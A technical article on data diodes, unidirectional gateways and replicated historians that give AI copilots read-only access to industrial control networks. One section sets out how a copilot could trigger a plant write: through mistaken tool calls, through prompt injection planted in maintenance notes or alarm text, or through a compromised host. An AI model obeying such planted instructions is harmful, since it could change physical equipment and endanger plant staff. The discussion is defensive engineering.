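# Unidirectional Gateways and Zone Architectures for Read-Only AI Access to Industrial Plants

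## Plant control networks and what read-only access means

A unidirectional gateway copies data out of an industrial control network through hardware that can carry signals in only one direction. Plants install these gateways so that people and software outside can see what the process is doing but cannot interfere with it. The control network is part of the plant's operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. OT is distinct from business IT, which handles email, orders and accounts.

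AI analytics programs and copilots (assistants built on a language model that answer questions from operators or engineers and make suggestions to them) need process data, and the most direct source is the network that carries commands to valves and motors. Many plant owners want the AI only to read the data. The usual term for this is "read-only" access, but it covers arrangements that differ greatly in what has to go wrong before a command reaches a machine.

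### From a furnace to an office

A sensor in the pipe leaving a refinery furnace measures the oil's temperature and sends it to a controller, an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors and breakers. The controller compares the measurement with a set point, the temperature the operators want, and adjusts the fuel valve to reduce the difference. The US standards agency NIST calls this a control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Such loops repeat at intervals from milliseconds to minutes.

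Engineers often describe a plant using the Purdue model, which numbers its networks by their distance from the physical process. The furnace's sensor and fuel valve sit at level 0 and its controller at level 1. Level 2 holds the operator displays and the supervisory software for one process or production line. The operator watches the furnace temperature there and can enter a new set point, which is sent to the controller. Commands and measurements therefore share a network by design. In one of NIST's example systems, a control centre polls its field devices at set intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends them new set points over the same connections.

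Level 3 contains systems that serve the whole site. The best known is the historian, a database of time-stamped process values that lets an engineer look up how a furnace was running at 03:00 last Tuesday. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. An analyst there who wants to know why the furnace burned more fuel last month needs the historian's records.

The analyst's computer should not connect directly to the historian. NIST recommends a demilitarized zone (DMZ) between levels 3 and 4, a buffer network whose servers handle all traffic between the control network and the business network. According to the industrial software vendor Software Toolbox, security practitioners added this layer, now called level 3.5, to the original Purdue model. Plants often put a replica historian there, which users query instead of the original. A furnace temperature reading passes through a controller, a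 supervisory system and one or two databases before it reaches the analyst, and each of those connections is two-way unless someone has made it one-way.

### What a copilot does with plant data

The copilot usually takes the analyst's place in this chain. *Industrial AI Assistant* (Warda, 2026) describes the steps in a product from AVEVA, a large supplier of industrial software. A user types a question such as "What is the turbine status at site 3?" A language model identifies what the user wants, and the system checks the question against its guardrails. The software then searches for the right kind of data, retrieves it "with permissions applied", and writes an answer with citations and charts. In Warda's example, the turbine is producing 998 kW against an average of 990 kW in a 13 m/s wind. None of these steps requires being able to change anything in the plant.

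Other suppliers put the assistant closer to the equipment. Honeywell (2025) announced a pilot of its Experion Operations Assistant with control room operators at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. Emerson builds a generative assistant into its control system for power stations and water works. *Ovation Virtual Advisor Brings Trusted Industrial AI to Power and Water Operations* describes an assistant that runs on a server supplied by Emerson and has access to live operating conditions, configuration and system history. It gives advice, which people review before deciding what to do. Emerson's assistant differs from the usual pattern described in joint guidance from December 2025 by CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies. In that pattern, language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, on data that may come from an export, while the machine learning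 at levels 0 to 3 is mostly of older, predictive kinds.

Plants are also connecting general-purpose models to their own databases. AVEVA's *Enhancing Maintenance with PI MCP Server and Generative AI* summarizes a talk on how Mitsubishi Heavy Industries did this for the gas turbines it monitors around the world. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for giving a language model a list of tools it can call. Whether such an assistant is read-only depends first on which tools are on the list.

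### Why a read is also a message inward

On most industrial networks, reading data from a device requires an exchange of messages. In Modbus, a protocol in use since 1979, a client sends a request, and the device performs the requested action and sends a reply, according to the Modbus Organization's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification* (2012). A one-byte function code in the request determines the action. Code 03 reads registers (numbered slots in the device's memory) and code 06 writes one.

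The specification's example of a write puts the value 3 into register 2. The table below shows it beside a read request for three registers starting at register 2.

| Request | Function code | Address | Last two bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read three registers, starting at register 2 | 03 | 00 01 | 00 03 (how many to read) |
| Write the value 3 into register 2 | 06 | 00 01 | 00 03 (the new value) |

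The two messages are the same length and differ in one byte. If register 2 holds the furnace set point, that byte determines whether the message only reads the set point or changes it. The basic message also has no field for the sender's identity. It contains a device address, the function code, the data and an error check. The Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides* describes a newer variant that adds certificates to authenticate both ends, but the protocol still includes the write codes.

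Some newer protocols let a client subscribe once and then receive updates as they occur. This reduces traffic, but the client still has to send a request to subscribe. An AI that can request the furnace temperature therefore has a channel into the control network, and that channel can often carry commands too.

### A permission, a firewall rule or a missing signal

The most common form of read-only access is a software permission. OPC UA, a protocol that many plants use to exchange data between systems from different manufacturers, gives each value a byte of access flags. According to the OPC Foundation's *8.57 AccessLevelType*, bit 0 marks the current value as readable and bit 1 marks it as writeable. Accounts can also be restricted by role. Among the standard roles in the OPC Foundation's *OPC Unified Architecture, Part 3*, an Observer may browse and read, while an Operator may also write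 some values. An AI with an Observer account should therefore be unable to change the set point.

A write can get through only if a setting is wrong or the software that enforces it has a flaw. Settings are easy to get wrong. Modbus, for example, defines some tables of values as read-only, but the Modbus Organization also accepts devices in which all the tables overlay one another, which it calls "very common". On such a device, a write to a writable table can change the values in a read-only one.

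The read-only limit may also be enforced in the wrong program. Nodeblue's *ignition-mcp-server* is a free connector that lets AI agents read live values and history from Ignition, a widely used supervisory system for plants. Writing is off by default, and the start-up option "--enable-writes" turns it on. Nodeblue warns that the write tools can actuate real equipment and advises against enabling them on production systems without fully understanding what the agent may touch.

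That default is sensible, but it is set in the connector, and the plant's own system may not enforce it. Nodeblue's set-up instructions list four access points to create on the Ignition side, one of which writes values and another of which runs scripts. A plant that creates all four has a working write interface whether or not the connector uses it. Nodeblue's example of a read-only live connection also logs in under the user name "admin". If that account has administrator rights, only the absence of one word on a command line stops the model from changing the furnace's settings. The connector gained live writes in version 0.3 but did not block them by default until version 0.5.

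A firewall limits access from outside the AI's software by passing or dropping traffic between two networks according to rules. NIST advises permitting connections only between adjacent levels, so that a level 4 computer cannot connect to a controller. Such rules restrict who can send a request and to where, but they do not by themselves separate reads from writes, since ordinary Modbus uses the same network port (502) for both.

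Some industrial firewalls can inspect messages and drop them by function code. Blocking only the four obvious write codes (05, 06, 15 and 16) still lets through 21 and 22, which also write, and 23, which reads and writes in a single message. Manufacturers can also define their own codes in two reserved ranges. A rule that lists the few codes to allow is therefore much safer than one that lists the codes to block.

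Other plants permit only connections that the control network opens. This stops outside machines from starting a connection, but replies still come back through the open one, and a program on the inside has to process them. NIST reports that plants vary considerably in how strictly they control outbound traffic, and recommends making outbound rules as strict as inbound ones. Under any of these rules, a write can get through if the rule is too broad, or if an attacker exploits a flaw in the firewall's software or uses its administrator's password to reconfigure it.

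The remaining kind of read-only access has no return signal. A data diode is hardware that carries signals in one direction only, typically as light along a fibre from a transmitter on the plant side. Together with software on each side that copies servers and databases across, it forms a unidirectional gateway. NIST presents these gateways as an alternative to firewalls, and gives the example of one between levels 2 and 3 that may protect the controllers from an incident at level 3 or above. Someone would have to go to the cabinet and change the equipment before a write could pass over this link, because no password or software update can enable it.

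A unidirectional gateway blocks ordinary reads as well as writes, because the AI cannot send a request through it. Software on the plant side has to send values out without a request, and the AI can use only what arrives.

### How an AI could cause a write

The simplest way for an AI with a live two-way connection to cause a write is by mistake. Language models sometimes produce plausible but false output, and CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. A model with a write tool can call it at the wrong moment or on the wrong value. Warda concedes that AVEVA's assistant may struggle to find information where plants use unexpected data names, and a model that picks the wrong tag when reading could also pick the wrong one when writing. Broad tools increase this risk. Nodeblue's script tool runs any Python code on the Ignition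 server. The example of its use is a read, but a plant that enables the tool for reading also enables writing.

The model may also follow instructions that an attacker has planted (prompt injection). A copilot reads maintenance documents, alarm settings and notes on individual values, and an attacker who can edit one of those can put a command in it. The model can't reliably distinguish text it should report from text it should act on. The attacker needs access only to something the copilot will read, not to the control network.

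An intruder who takes over the computer running the AI gains its connection and stored passwords, and the model's good behaviour no longer protects the plant. The intruder can ignore the connector and send Modbus requests directly, if the network allows it. CISA and ASD's ACSC address this risk when they advise plants to design the data flow so that the AI is not "a persistent attack path into OT". The host may also be easier to reach than its owner thinks. In Nodeblue's example for remote use, the connector runs on an engineering workstation and listens on all of its network interfaces, and the example command includes no password.

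A misconfigured account causes no writes on its own, but it can let a mistaken or injected write take effect. Such a write returns an error if the account has an Observer role, but it may change how the furnace runs if the account has an Operator role. An engineer in a hurry might assign the Operator role because some display would not load without it.

There is also commercial pressure in this direction. In *Genix APM Copilot transforms asset performance with AI*, ABB advertises that users can "retrieve data, issue commands and execute tasks" by chat. Those commands appear to go to maintenance software, not to valves. Still, a product that at first only answers questions can gain the ability to act in a later version, and plant staff who rely on a software permission to keep it read-only have to notice the change.

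If a link out of the plant has no return signal, neither a bad tool call nor a stolen password can send a command back through it, because the receiving end has no transmitter. The plant therefore no longer has to trust the model, its host or its account settings to keep commands off that link. How much protection this gives depends on whether the hardware really cannot carry anything inward, and on what other ways into the plant remain.

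## How a data diode blocks the return path

An ordinary fibre-optic link has two fibres. The equipment at each end transmits light into one fibre and reads from the other with an optical sensor, so messages can travel both ways at once. A data diode leaves out one of the fibres. Stevens (1999), in *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode*, calls the missing cable the essential part of the device.

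In a plant, the diode's light source is on the control network's side and its sensor is outside. A command could travel back only if someone installed a transmitter outside and a receiver inside the plant.

Suppliers package this in different ways. Waterfall Security's unidirectional gateways have a laser on one circuit board and a photocell on another. BAE Systems sells a box that works as a one-way fibre repeater, with an input port and an output port. Curt Nilsen, who built an early version at the US weapons laboratory Sandia, explained in Sandia's *One-way network link keeps systems secure* that data can't go the other way because the photodetector can't emit light.

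Many standard network devices do not transmit unless they also detect incoming light, which complicates the design. Stevens worked around this by adding a third transceiver solely to shine a signal at the sender. In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) used an optical splitter, which sends half of the transmitter's light to the outside and the other half back to the sender's own sensor. They covered the unused transmit port on the receiving side with electrical tape.

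In that home-made version, the sending side still has a working sensor, and the link is one-way only because of how someone plugged in the fibres. A person with access to the cabinet could rewire it. Stevens therefore recommends physical protection, and checking that no fibre runs from the receiving side's transmit port back to the sender and that nobody has swapped the receiving sensor for a part that can also transmit. Stevens also rules out, for diodes, equipment that uses a single fibre for both directions.

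The two networks must also share no other connection. On Story and den Besten's test bench, an ordinary Ethernet cable also joined the two computers so that the sender could start and stop programs on the receiver. That was harmless in a laboratory, but the same cable in a plant would make the diode pointless. Power wiring is a less obvious shared connection. *Protecting Networks with Intelligent Diodes* (Dahlstrom and Taylor, 2022) describes a gateway with a separate power supply for each side, to prevent attacks through the power line.

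### From classified networks to plants

Defence researchers developed data diodes to stop secrets leaking out of classified networks. These networks often need data from less secret ones, such as news or sensor readings. A diode pointing into the classified network lets that data in without opening a path out. The idea goes back at least to *Designing provably correct information networks with digital diodes* (Cohen, 1988). Australia's defence research organisation, where Stevens worked, had built an optical diode by 1995.

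The same organisation developed Starlight, which lets people at secure computers use insecure networks such as the internet. According to DST Group's *Starlight*, more than 4,500 devices were in daily use around the world by October 2002. In the United States, Nilsen was working on arms control monitoring and wanted to send unclassified measurements to users on both classified and unclassified systems. Owl Computing Technologies licensed the design and sold it as a product.

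The plant diode points the other way, letting data out but not in. Stevens proposed this use in 1999 for two networks of equal secrecy, one of them under stricter control. If data can only leave the stricter network, nobody on the other one, including its system administrators, can alter the original data or reconfigure the machines that hold it. Stevens's examples were a bank that publishes selected records to staff and customers, and a database whose owner lets others read a copy.

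Story and den Besten explain a security model for each direction of flow. The Bell-LaPadula model deals with secrecy. If information cannot leave a system, its secrets are safe even after an attacker has taken it over. The Biba model deals with integrity. If a trusted system cannot receive information from less trusted ones, they cannot corrupt it. A plant with an outward diode relies on the Biba model, and the diode does not protect the secrecy of the data the plant sends out.

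### NIST's two definitions

The NIST glossary defines a data diode as "a network appliance or device that allows data to travel only in one direction". It lists "unidirectional gateway", "deterministic one-way boundary device" and "unidirectional network" as other names for it.

NIST defines a *unidirectional gateway* more strictly, as one-way hardware combined with software that copies databases and imitates servers. The hardware must be "physically unable" to send anything back to the source network.

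The two entries come from the same NIST guide but don't quite agree, since one treats the terms as synonyms and the other reserves "gateway" for hardware plus software. Waterfall Security tells customers that NIST defines the diode as the hardware part of a gateway, which is a sensible usage but a clearer distinction than NIST's text makes. More importantly, the phrase "physically unable" appears only in the gateway entry, so a box that has a return path and blocks it with software could meet NIST's definition of a data diode.

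### Why an ordinary connection fails

To send furnace readings across a diode over Ethernet, a server inside the plant first needs the hardware address of the receiving machine. It broadcasts a query to get the address, and the query crosses the diode, but the answer can't come back. An engineer has to enter the address by hand or use software that broadcasts the data to every machine on the far side.

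TCP, the protocol beneath most web, file and database traffic, fails next. It opens a connection with a three-step handshake in which one machine sends a request, the other accepts, and the first confirms. The plant's request reaches the outside machine, but the acceptance can't get back. The plant's server repeats the request a few times, then gives up without sending any readings.

Skipping the handshake would not help much, because a TCP sender transmits only a limited amount of data before waiting for an acknowledgement. If none comes, it treats the data as lost and resends it at increasing intervals until it drops the connection.

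Diode software therefore uses UDP, a simpler protocol that sends packets without a handshake or acknowledgements. The connection can still look normal to the systems on either side. Story and den Besten give a short script that does this for MQTT, a messaging protocol common among industrial sensors. One copy of the script subscribes to the plant's message server like any other client and sends what it receives as a one-way stream. A second copy reads the stream and publishes the messages to another server in the business network. Each copy communicates in both directions with its own server, but only the one-way stream passes between the copies. Commercial gateways use the same approach to copy whole databases and servers.

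UDP has no acknowledgements, so the sender cannot tell whether its data arrived. Dillon (2026) notes in *Data Diodes and Store-and-Forward*, an article for Software Toolbox, that this also removes the usual means of detecting an outage and recovering the missing data. If the fibre breaks, a server in the plant can keep sending readings for a week while its logs record every transmission as successful.

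Engineers have tried to restore a little feedback to the sender. The US Naval Research Laboratory designed a "pump" with a large channel in the permitted direction and a small return channel for acknowledgements. Stevens describes the data diode as the limiting case, in which the return channel has no capacity. Dahlstrom and Taylor, whose company sells the device they write about, have patented what they call a turnstile. The diode intercepts the receiver's acknowledgement, and a circuit inside the diode generates a new one for the sender.

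Dahlstrom and Taylor write that no information crosses from the output to the input, which seems to conflict with the mechanism's purpose of confirming delivery. The sender's acknowledgement is evidence of delivery only if it depends on the receiver's, and in that case one bit (the transfer succeeded) has travelled back into the protected network. One bit per file is very little information, and an outsider could not use it to write a furnace set point unless a program inside were already waiting for such signals. Stevens was stricter, and advised against sending even a list of missing files back electronically, because it could act as a covert channel.

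### Sending data more than once

Because the receiver can't send back a request for a missing packet, the sender has to transmit redundant data in advance. The simplest way is to send everything twice. Nilsen's patent, *Method for transferring data from an unsecured computer to a secured computer* (1997), describes this approach, with a warning device on the receiving side that goes off if both copies contain errors.

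Sending each packet more than once makes lost readings much rarer. Suppose the plant sends 1,000 readings a second, each in its own packet, and the link loses 1 packet in 1,000 at random. If the sender transmits each packet once, the link loses one reading every second on average. If it transmits each packet twice, a reading is lost only when both copies are, which has a probability of 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. That happens about once every 17 minutes. With three copies, the probability is one in a billion, and the plant loses a reading about once every 12 days.

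Three copies triple the traffic. An erasure code, a kind of forward error correction, does better for less. The sender groups the data packets into blocks of *k* and computes *r* repair packets from each block, making *n* = *k* + *r* packets in all. With an ideal code, the receiver can rebuild the block from any *k* of the *n* packets. The block therefore fails only if more than *r* of them go missing. If the link loses each packet independently with probability *p*, the probability of failure is

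P(block fails) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) · *p*^*i* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *r* + 1 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* packets out of *n*.

If each block has 20 data packets and 4 repair packets, it fails when 5 or more of the 24 are lost. There are 42,504 ways to lose 5 packets out of 24, each with a probability of about 10^−15, so the chance that a block fails is about 4 in 100 billion. At 50 blocks a second, one block fails about every 15 years.

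| Method | Extra traffic | Average time between losses |
|---|---|---|
| Each packet once | none | 1 second |
| Each packet twice | 100% | about 17 minutes |
| Each packet three times | 200% | about 12 days |
| 20 data packets plus 4 repair packets | 20% | about 15 years |

### When losses come in bursts

Those figures assume that packets are lost independently, but on a real diode one loss usually makes the next more likely. Story and den Besten sent terabytes of data through their link and recorded which packets failed to arrive. In 99.99% of cases, the fibre had delivered the packet but the receiving computer had discarded it. Its program had read incoming data too slowly, so the buffer filled up and the computer dropped every packet that arrived while it was full. Losses therefore came in clusters of neighbouring packets.

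Clustered packet losses can cancel the benefit of sending a second copy. For example, the average loss could still be 1 packet in 1,000 but come as a run of 100 lost packets in every 100,000. If the sender transmits the two copies of each reading back to back, each run destroys both copies of about 50 readings. With two copies, the link carries 2,000 packets a second, so a run comes every 50 seconds. The plant therefore loses an average of about one reading a second, the same as if it had sent each reading once.

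Sending the two copies of a packet further apart helps protect against clustered losses. Story and den Besten's program, pydiode, sends a group of 100 packets and then repeats the whole group. The two copies of a packet are 100 places apart, so no run of up to 100 lost packets can remove both. Most of the loss clusters they measured were much shorter, but one transfer lost 109 packets close together. A group size of 100 is therefore reasonable, though it doesn't guarantee that one copy of every packet arrives.

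With an erasure code, the same idea is called interleaving. The sender assigns packets to several blocks in turn, so a burst of losses takes a few packets from each block instead of ruining one. UDPcast, a free program that Story and den Besten tested, can spread data over 8 blocks, called stripes, each with 128 data packets and 16 repair packets. A run of 128 lost packets then removes 16 from each stripe, the most it can repair.

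The measurements fit this arithmetic. With 8 repair packets per stripe, UDPcast should survive a run of about 64 lost packets. When the receiver's buffer overflowed, successful transfers lost a median of 7 packets and failed ones a median of 238. With 32 repair packets per stripe, all 10,000 transfers succeeded at a speed limit of 500 or 750 megabits a second.

Interleaving adds delay, because the receiver may need the rest of a group before it can rebuild a missing packet. At hundreds of megabits a second, the wait is milliseconds. At 1,000 packets a second, the 1,152 packets of 8 interleaved stripes take more than a second to send, so a rebuilt furnace reading would arrive about a second late. That would rarely matter to an analyst or a copilot. A sender can shorten the delay by using smaller groups, but they protect less against long bursts of packet loss.

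### Noticing what did not arrive

Some data will eventually be lost no matter how many spare packets the sender adds, so the receiver needs a way to detect the loss. The usual method is to number the packets. If packet 4,713 follows packet 4,711, packet 4,712 is missing. In pydiode, each packet has a seven-byte header with its number and the size of its group. At the end, the sender transmits a digest (a short value computed from all the data), which the receiver compares with one it computes from the data it received.

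Sequence numbers reveal a gap only when a later packet arrives. If the fibre breaks after packet 4,711, no later packet comes, and from outside the break looks the same as a period with no new data. The sender therefore transmits a short message, called a heartbeat, at fixed intervals, for example every five seconds, whether or not any value has changed. After a few missed heartbeats, software on the outside raises an alarm. If each heartbeat includes the latest sequence number, the receiver can also detect that the last packet before a quiet spell went missing. Stevens suggested a similar method, in which the sender transmits at regular intervals a list of everything it has sent, so that even a lost list is noticeable.

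Missing the opening message can cause just as much trouble. In one UDPcast trial, the receiving program was still running hours after the transfer should have finished. Story and den Besten concluded that it had missed the sender's first packet, which announces the transfer. The receiver had no way to request it again. When they reran the sender, the receiver finished normally.

People outside the plant can notice a loss, but only the plant side can resend the data. In Stevens's prototype, a program on the receiving side lists the serial numbers of missing files, a person takes the list to the other network, and a second program there resends the files from its store. Recovery is also manual in Cogent DataHub, a commercial product for moving industrial data. A user on the sending side moves the starting point of the transmission back to before the failure, which recovers the missing history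 but duplicates some of the rest. A receiver that has failed and restarted gets nothing until the sender's next periodic refresh of the connection.

Dillon distinguishes between an accurate current state and a complete history. If an AI copilot on the receiving side misses one furnace temperature, the next reading replaces it a second later, and the copilot still reports the current temperature correctly. If it misses the only record that a pump tripped and restarted, its count of last night's trips will be wrong, and nothing in its data will show the error. A copilot that doesn't check the heartbeat or the age of a value can also present a three-hour-old temperature as current.

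### Measured speed and loss

The earliest test Stevens cites, from 1998, reached 98% of the capacity of a 10-megabit link without losing data. The testers had enlarged the receiving computer's buffers and given the receiving program high priority.

Story and den Besten ran a much larger test in 2025 and 2026 with two small PCs and a gigabit link. They sent one gigabit of random data, checked whether it arrived intact, and repeated this 10,000 times for each setting. The table shows some of their Linux results. Lidi is a free program from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, and netcat is a general-purpose networking tool with no protection against data loss.

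| Program and setting | Transfers that succeeded | Average time per gigabit |
|---|---|---|
| netcat | 93.89% | 2.07 s, including a 1 s wait at the end |
| UDPcast, no repair packets, no speed limit | 78.79% | 1.61 s |
| UDPcast, 32 repair packets per 128, 750 Mbit/s limit | 100% | 3.98 s |
| lidi, 2% repair data (its default) | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
| lidi, 50% repair data | 100% | 1.61 s |
| pydiode, each packet twice | 100% | 2.35 s |

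The fastest setting with no failures, lidi with 50% repair data, delivered about 620 megabits a second. Most plants need far less for process values, since 10,000 readings a second of 100 bytes each come to 8 megabits a second. A 100% success rate over 10,000 attempts is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1 in 3,300.

The fibre itself was reliable. Apart from buffer overflows, about 1 packet in 50 million went missing for reasons that Story and den Besten could not explain. At 1,000 packets a second, that averages one packet every 14 hours, although those losses also came in clusters. The loss rate of 1 in 1,000 assumed above is therefore too high for a direct link with a fast receiver, but a receiver that can't keep up will lose more than that.

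Stevens recommended slowing the sender down if the receiver could not keep up. In later tests, this generally worked when the receiving program used a separate thread to save the data. When a single thread both received and saved the data, only 33% of transfers succeeded at 500 megabits a second, compared with more than 99% at full speed. A plant that buys or builds diode software should test it at the speed it will run at.

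These were two PCs of the same model connected by a direct cable, while a plant gateway has to run for years. It is hard to say how commercial products compare. Waterfall Security advertises speeds of up to 1 gigabit a second and BAE Systems up to 10, but Story and den Besten point out that vendors do not publish reliability data.

### What certification examines

Many diode makers advertise a Common Criteria certificate. Common Criteria is an international scheme in which an accredited laboratory evaluates a product against a list of security claims, and a certification body then reviews the result. The evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, measures how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product and its design, not how many kinds of attack it stops. A plus sign after the level means the evaluation included requirements beyond the standard set for that level.

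Diodes are among the few products certified at EAL7, the highest assurance level. According to DST Group, a Starlight device became the first security device with an EAL7 certificate in 2005, which required mathematical proofs that the design met its security objectives. The Danish maker Arbit announced that its diode was one of only two products listed at EAL7+. Such proofs are practical because a diode does so little. Wesselingh (2023), writing for the Dutch maker Fox Crypto, set out the claims for its Fort Fox diode in 24 pages. TrustCB, which certified the diode, describes it as a network that lets data travel in only one direction. Stevens expected a pump with an acknowledgement channel to be much harder to evaluate.

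The certificate normally does not cover the servers on either side of the diode or the software on them that copies data. Arbit states that its certificate applies to the evaluated hardware platform. TÜV Rheinland Nederland, which has issued certificates under the Dutch scheme, limits them to a specific version of the product in its evaluated configuration and adds that a certificate is not an endorsement.

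This exclusion does little harm to the blocking of commands. Stevens argues that only the one-way optical link has to be trustworthy, and that the guarantee holds even if both sides run malicious software. The exclusion matters more for the data. A plant can install an EAL7+ diode and still have copying software that drops readings or delivers them with the wrong timestamps. Evaluators also do not visit the plant, so they can't know whether someone has run a second cable around the diode.

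### Diodes made of software or reprogrammable chips

Some products with "diode" in their name have a return path and block it. Isode, a maker of messaging software, distinguishes application-level diodes from low-level hardware ones. Its M-Guard is an application-level diode that passes XML messages (structured text) in one direction. The German company Infodas sells an appliance that does the same for email, web and TCP traffic. These products can be convenient because they work with protocols that an optical diode breaks. But software enforces the one-way rule, and a flaw in it could let traffic through in the wrong direction. The software is much smaller and more specialised than a typical firewall, which makes it easier to check, but the plant still relies on it being correct.

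Dahlstrom and Taylor's device falls between a software diode and an optical one. It uses a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits are set by a configuration file loaded into it. The chip sits between two ordinary two-way network ports. One circuit inspects outgoing packets and passes the permitted ones, and another discards everything that arrives from outside. The device runs no operating system or other software, so an attacker has far less to exploit than in a firewall.

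The wiring for inward traffic is still there, however, and the chip's configuration determines what happens to that traffic. Dahlstrom and Taylor also describe configuring the same hardware as a "TCP diode", which passes data packets one way and TCP's synchronization packets the other. An administrator can use a third network port to monitor the device or load new circuits while it runs. Whoever controls that port could in principle change what the diode blocks, so a plant would have to guard it as carefully as a firewall's administrator password.

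Isode's list of low-level hardware diodes includes both FPGA-based and optical ones, so a buyer can't tell from the word "hardware" alone whether a return path exists. The buyer can ask the supplier what someone would have to change for a packet to travel inward. If the answer is a setting or a configuration file rather than a physical part, someone might be able to change it over a network.

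## Replicated historians in a demilitarized zone

No request can cross a data diode into the plant, so gateway software maintains a copy of the plant's server outside, and the copy answers requests instead. A copilot that needs the furnace temperature, for example, queries this copy.

### Two programs and a copy

Two programs, one on each side of the diode, do the copying. Suppliers call them agents, although they involve no AI. Waterfall Security's *Data Diodes vs. Unidirectional Gateways* (2025) describes how they copy a historian. The inside agent logs in to the plant's historian like any other client and requests everything that has arrived since its last request. It sends the results through the diode as a stream of messages. The outside agent receives the stream, logs in to a second historian of the same make, and writes the values there. Users log in to this replica and work as they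 would with the original.

Only the stream between the agents crosses the boundary. Ginter points out in the 2013 conference paper *Unidirectional Security Gateways* that an attack on the replica, or a slow replica, therefore doesn't affect the industrial process. The control network can't detect whether the receiving equipment is switched on.

A controller has no database into which an agent could insert values, so the software imitates the device. The inside agent reads the registers of a Modbus controller at intervals and sends out a snapshot of them. The outside agent stores the snapshot and uses it to answer Modbus requests as the controller would. A copilot could read the correct furnace set point from this imitation. A write request would not change the furnace. The imitation would either return an error or alter its own copy, which the next snapshot would overwrite.

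Some products imitate only the TCP connection. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes a pair of proxies. The one in the plant acts as the TCP server, so it completes the handshake with the sending device, acknowledges the data and forwards the content to the one-way link. The one outside acts as the TCP client and delivers the content to its real destination. This works well for a device that sends log messages unprompted, but it doesn't help an analyst search a database in the plant, because the query still can't get in. Since the acknowledgements come from the proxy in the plant, the sending device may also record a successful delivery while the outside server is down.

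Ginter, who works for Waterfall Security, insists that gateways copy servers and do not proxy two-way protocols. Buyers should ask about this distinction even though it helps Waterfall's marketing, because if a product offers only proxies, someone has to write the software that lets a copilot query the arriving data.

### What can cross

Unidirectional gateways support historian data better than other plant data. Owl Cyber Defense's *Multiple Historian Support* (2019), a data sheet from a diode maker, lists what its software copies: new records, the latest value of each tag (a named data point, such as "furnace 2 outlet temperature"), the older archive, and the schema that defines the tags. With the schema and the archive, the outside agent can build a replica from nothing. The software can also merge several plants' historians into one replica, adding a site identifier to each tag to distinguish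 furnaces with the same name.

Tag definitions can reach the copy more slowly than values. OPSWAT's *AVEVA PI Connector*, the manual for a product that copies AVEVA's PI historian across a diode, describes a setting for how often the software sends the table of tags. The interval ranges from 12 minutes to 2 hours, so a new tag may take up to 2 hours to appear in the copy.

For OPC UA, a client inside the plant usually collects values from the plant's server, and a second server outside offers them to users. Owl Cyber Defense (2020) advertises scan intervals as short as 20 milliseconds. A free program on PyPI, the public index of Python software, does the same job with a "shadow server". Its developers tested it with 2,427 values at an interval of about 100 milliseconds, which used 1 to 2 megabytes a second before compression. The shadow server copies only values, so calling a function on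 it that would start a pump on the original server has no effect in the plant.

OPC UA also has a publish-subscribe form that, in principle, suits a diode better. According to the OPC Foundation's *PubSub Concepts*, publishers and subscribers often have no information about each other, so a publisher can send UDP messages across a one-way link without an imitation server. Each message can carry a sequence number, a timestamp and a status.

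To save bandwidth, the publisher may send mostly delta frames, which contain only the values that have changed, and send a key frame containing all the values after a set number of messages. On a one-way link, a lost delta frame leaves an error in place until the next key frame. With one message a second and a key frame every 60 messages, a subscriber that misses a set point change from 360 °C to 365 °C may keep showing 360 °C for almost a minute.

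Set-up is harder too. A subscriber needs a description of the message layout to decode the values, and several of the standard's methods for getting one involve contacting the publisher. Across a diode, either the publisher has to send the description unprompted or an engineer has to enter it by hand. A subscriber that misses an update to the description goes into an error state and can't request a new copy. Encryption raises the same problem, because a subscriber outside the plant can't request keys from a service inside it.

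An imitation server is preferable to publish-subscribe over UDP because existing software, including most copilot connectors, can already query such a server. Automation World's *How to Access Process Data Through a Data Diode* (2026) rejects publish-subscribe over UDP for a weaker reason, that UDP does not guarantee delivery, order or completeness. Repair packets can supply much of what UDP lacks, and the white paper promotes a competing product, Cogent DataHub.

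Alarms need more care than temperatures because each one is a single event. In the OPC Foundation's scheme, event messages have no key frames, so no later message makes up for a lost one. Commercial gateways do carry alarms. The OPC Foundation's *MetaDefender Optical Diode* (2026), a listing for an OPSWAT product, includes alarms and events from OPC Classic, the older version of the standard. Acknowledging an alarm on the replica would mark only the copy, so the alarm in the control room would keep sounding.

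Logs and files are easy to send because the inside computer can send them without waiting for a request. Ginter also describes software that captures a plant computer's display and sends the images out in real time, so that a supplier's specialist can watch and advise the staff by telephone. The images can show values that no historian records, but a copilot would have to read the numbers from them without tag names or quality codes.

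### One reading from the furnace to the copilot

Just after 14:00, the oil leaving the furnace warms from 360 °C to 362 °C, and an engineer in the office asks a copilot for the current temperature. The table traces the new reading. The delays are illustrative settings for an ordinary plant, not measurements.

| Step | What happens | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor to controller | The controller reads its inputs ten times a second | 0.1 s |
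| Controller to supervisory system | The supervisory server polls the controller every second | 1 s |
| Supervisory system to historian | An interface program collects changed values every second | 1 s |
| Historian to inside agent | The agent requests new values every 5 seconds | 5 s |
| Across the diode | The receiver may wait for repair packets | 1 s |
| Outside agent to replica | The agent writes the value into the replica | 1 s |
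| Replica to answer | The copilot interprets the question, queries the replica and writes a reply | 5 s |

The answer could therefore describe the furnace as it was about 14 seconds earlier. The diode accounts for at most one of those seconds. Most of the delay comes from the inside agent's polling interval and the language model. If the agent received updates every 100 milliseconds instead, the total would fall to about 9 seconds.

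The delay can be short when the data doesn't go to a language model. According to Stepanov, Lange and colleagues, in *Progress with Remote Participation Tools in ITER Control System*, the international fusion project ITER in France sends the positions and loads of its assembly-hall cranes to a centre 2,600 km away, where they animate a 3D model no more than a second later.

A 14-second delay hardly matters to someone studying last month's fuel use, but it would matter to an operator dealing with a fast upset, who should be looking at the control room display anyway.

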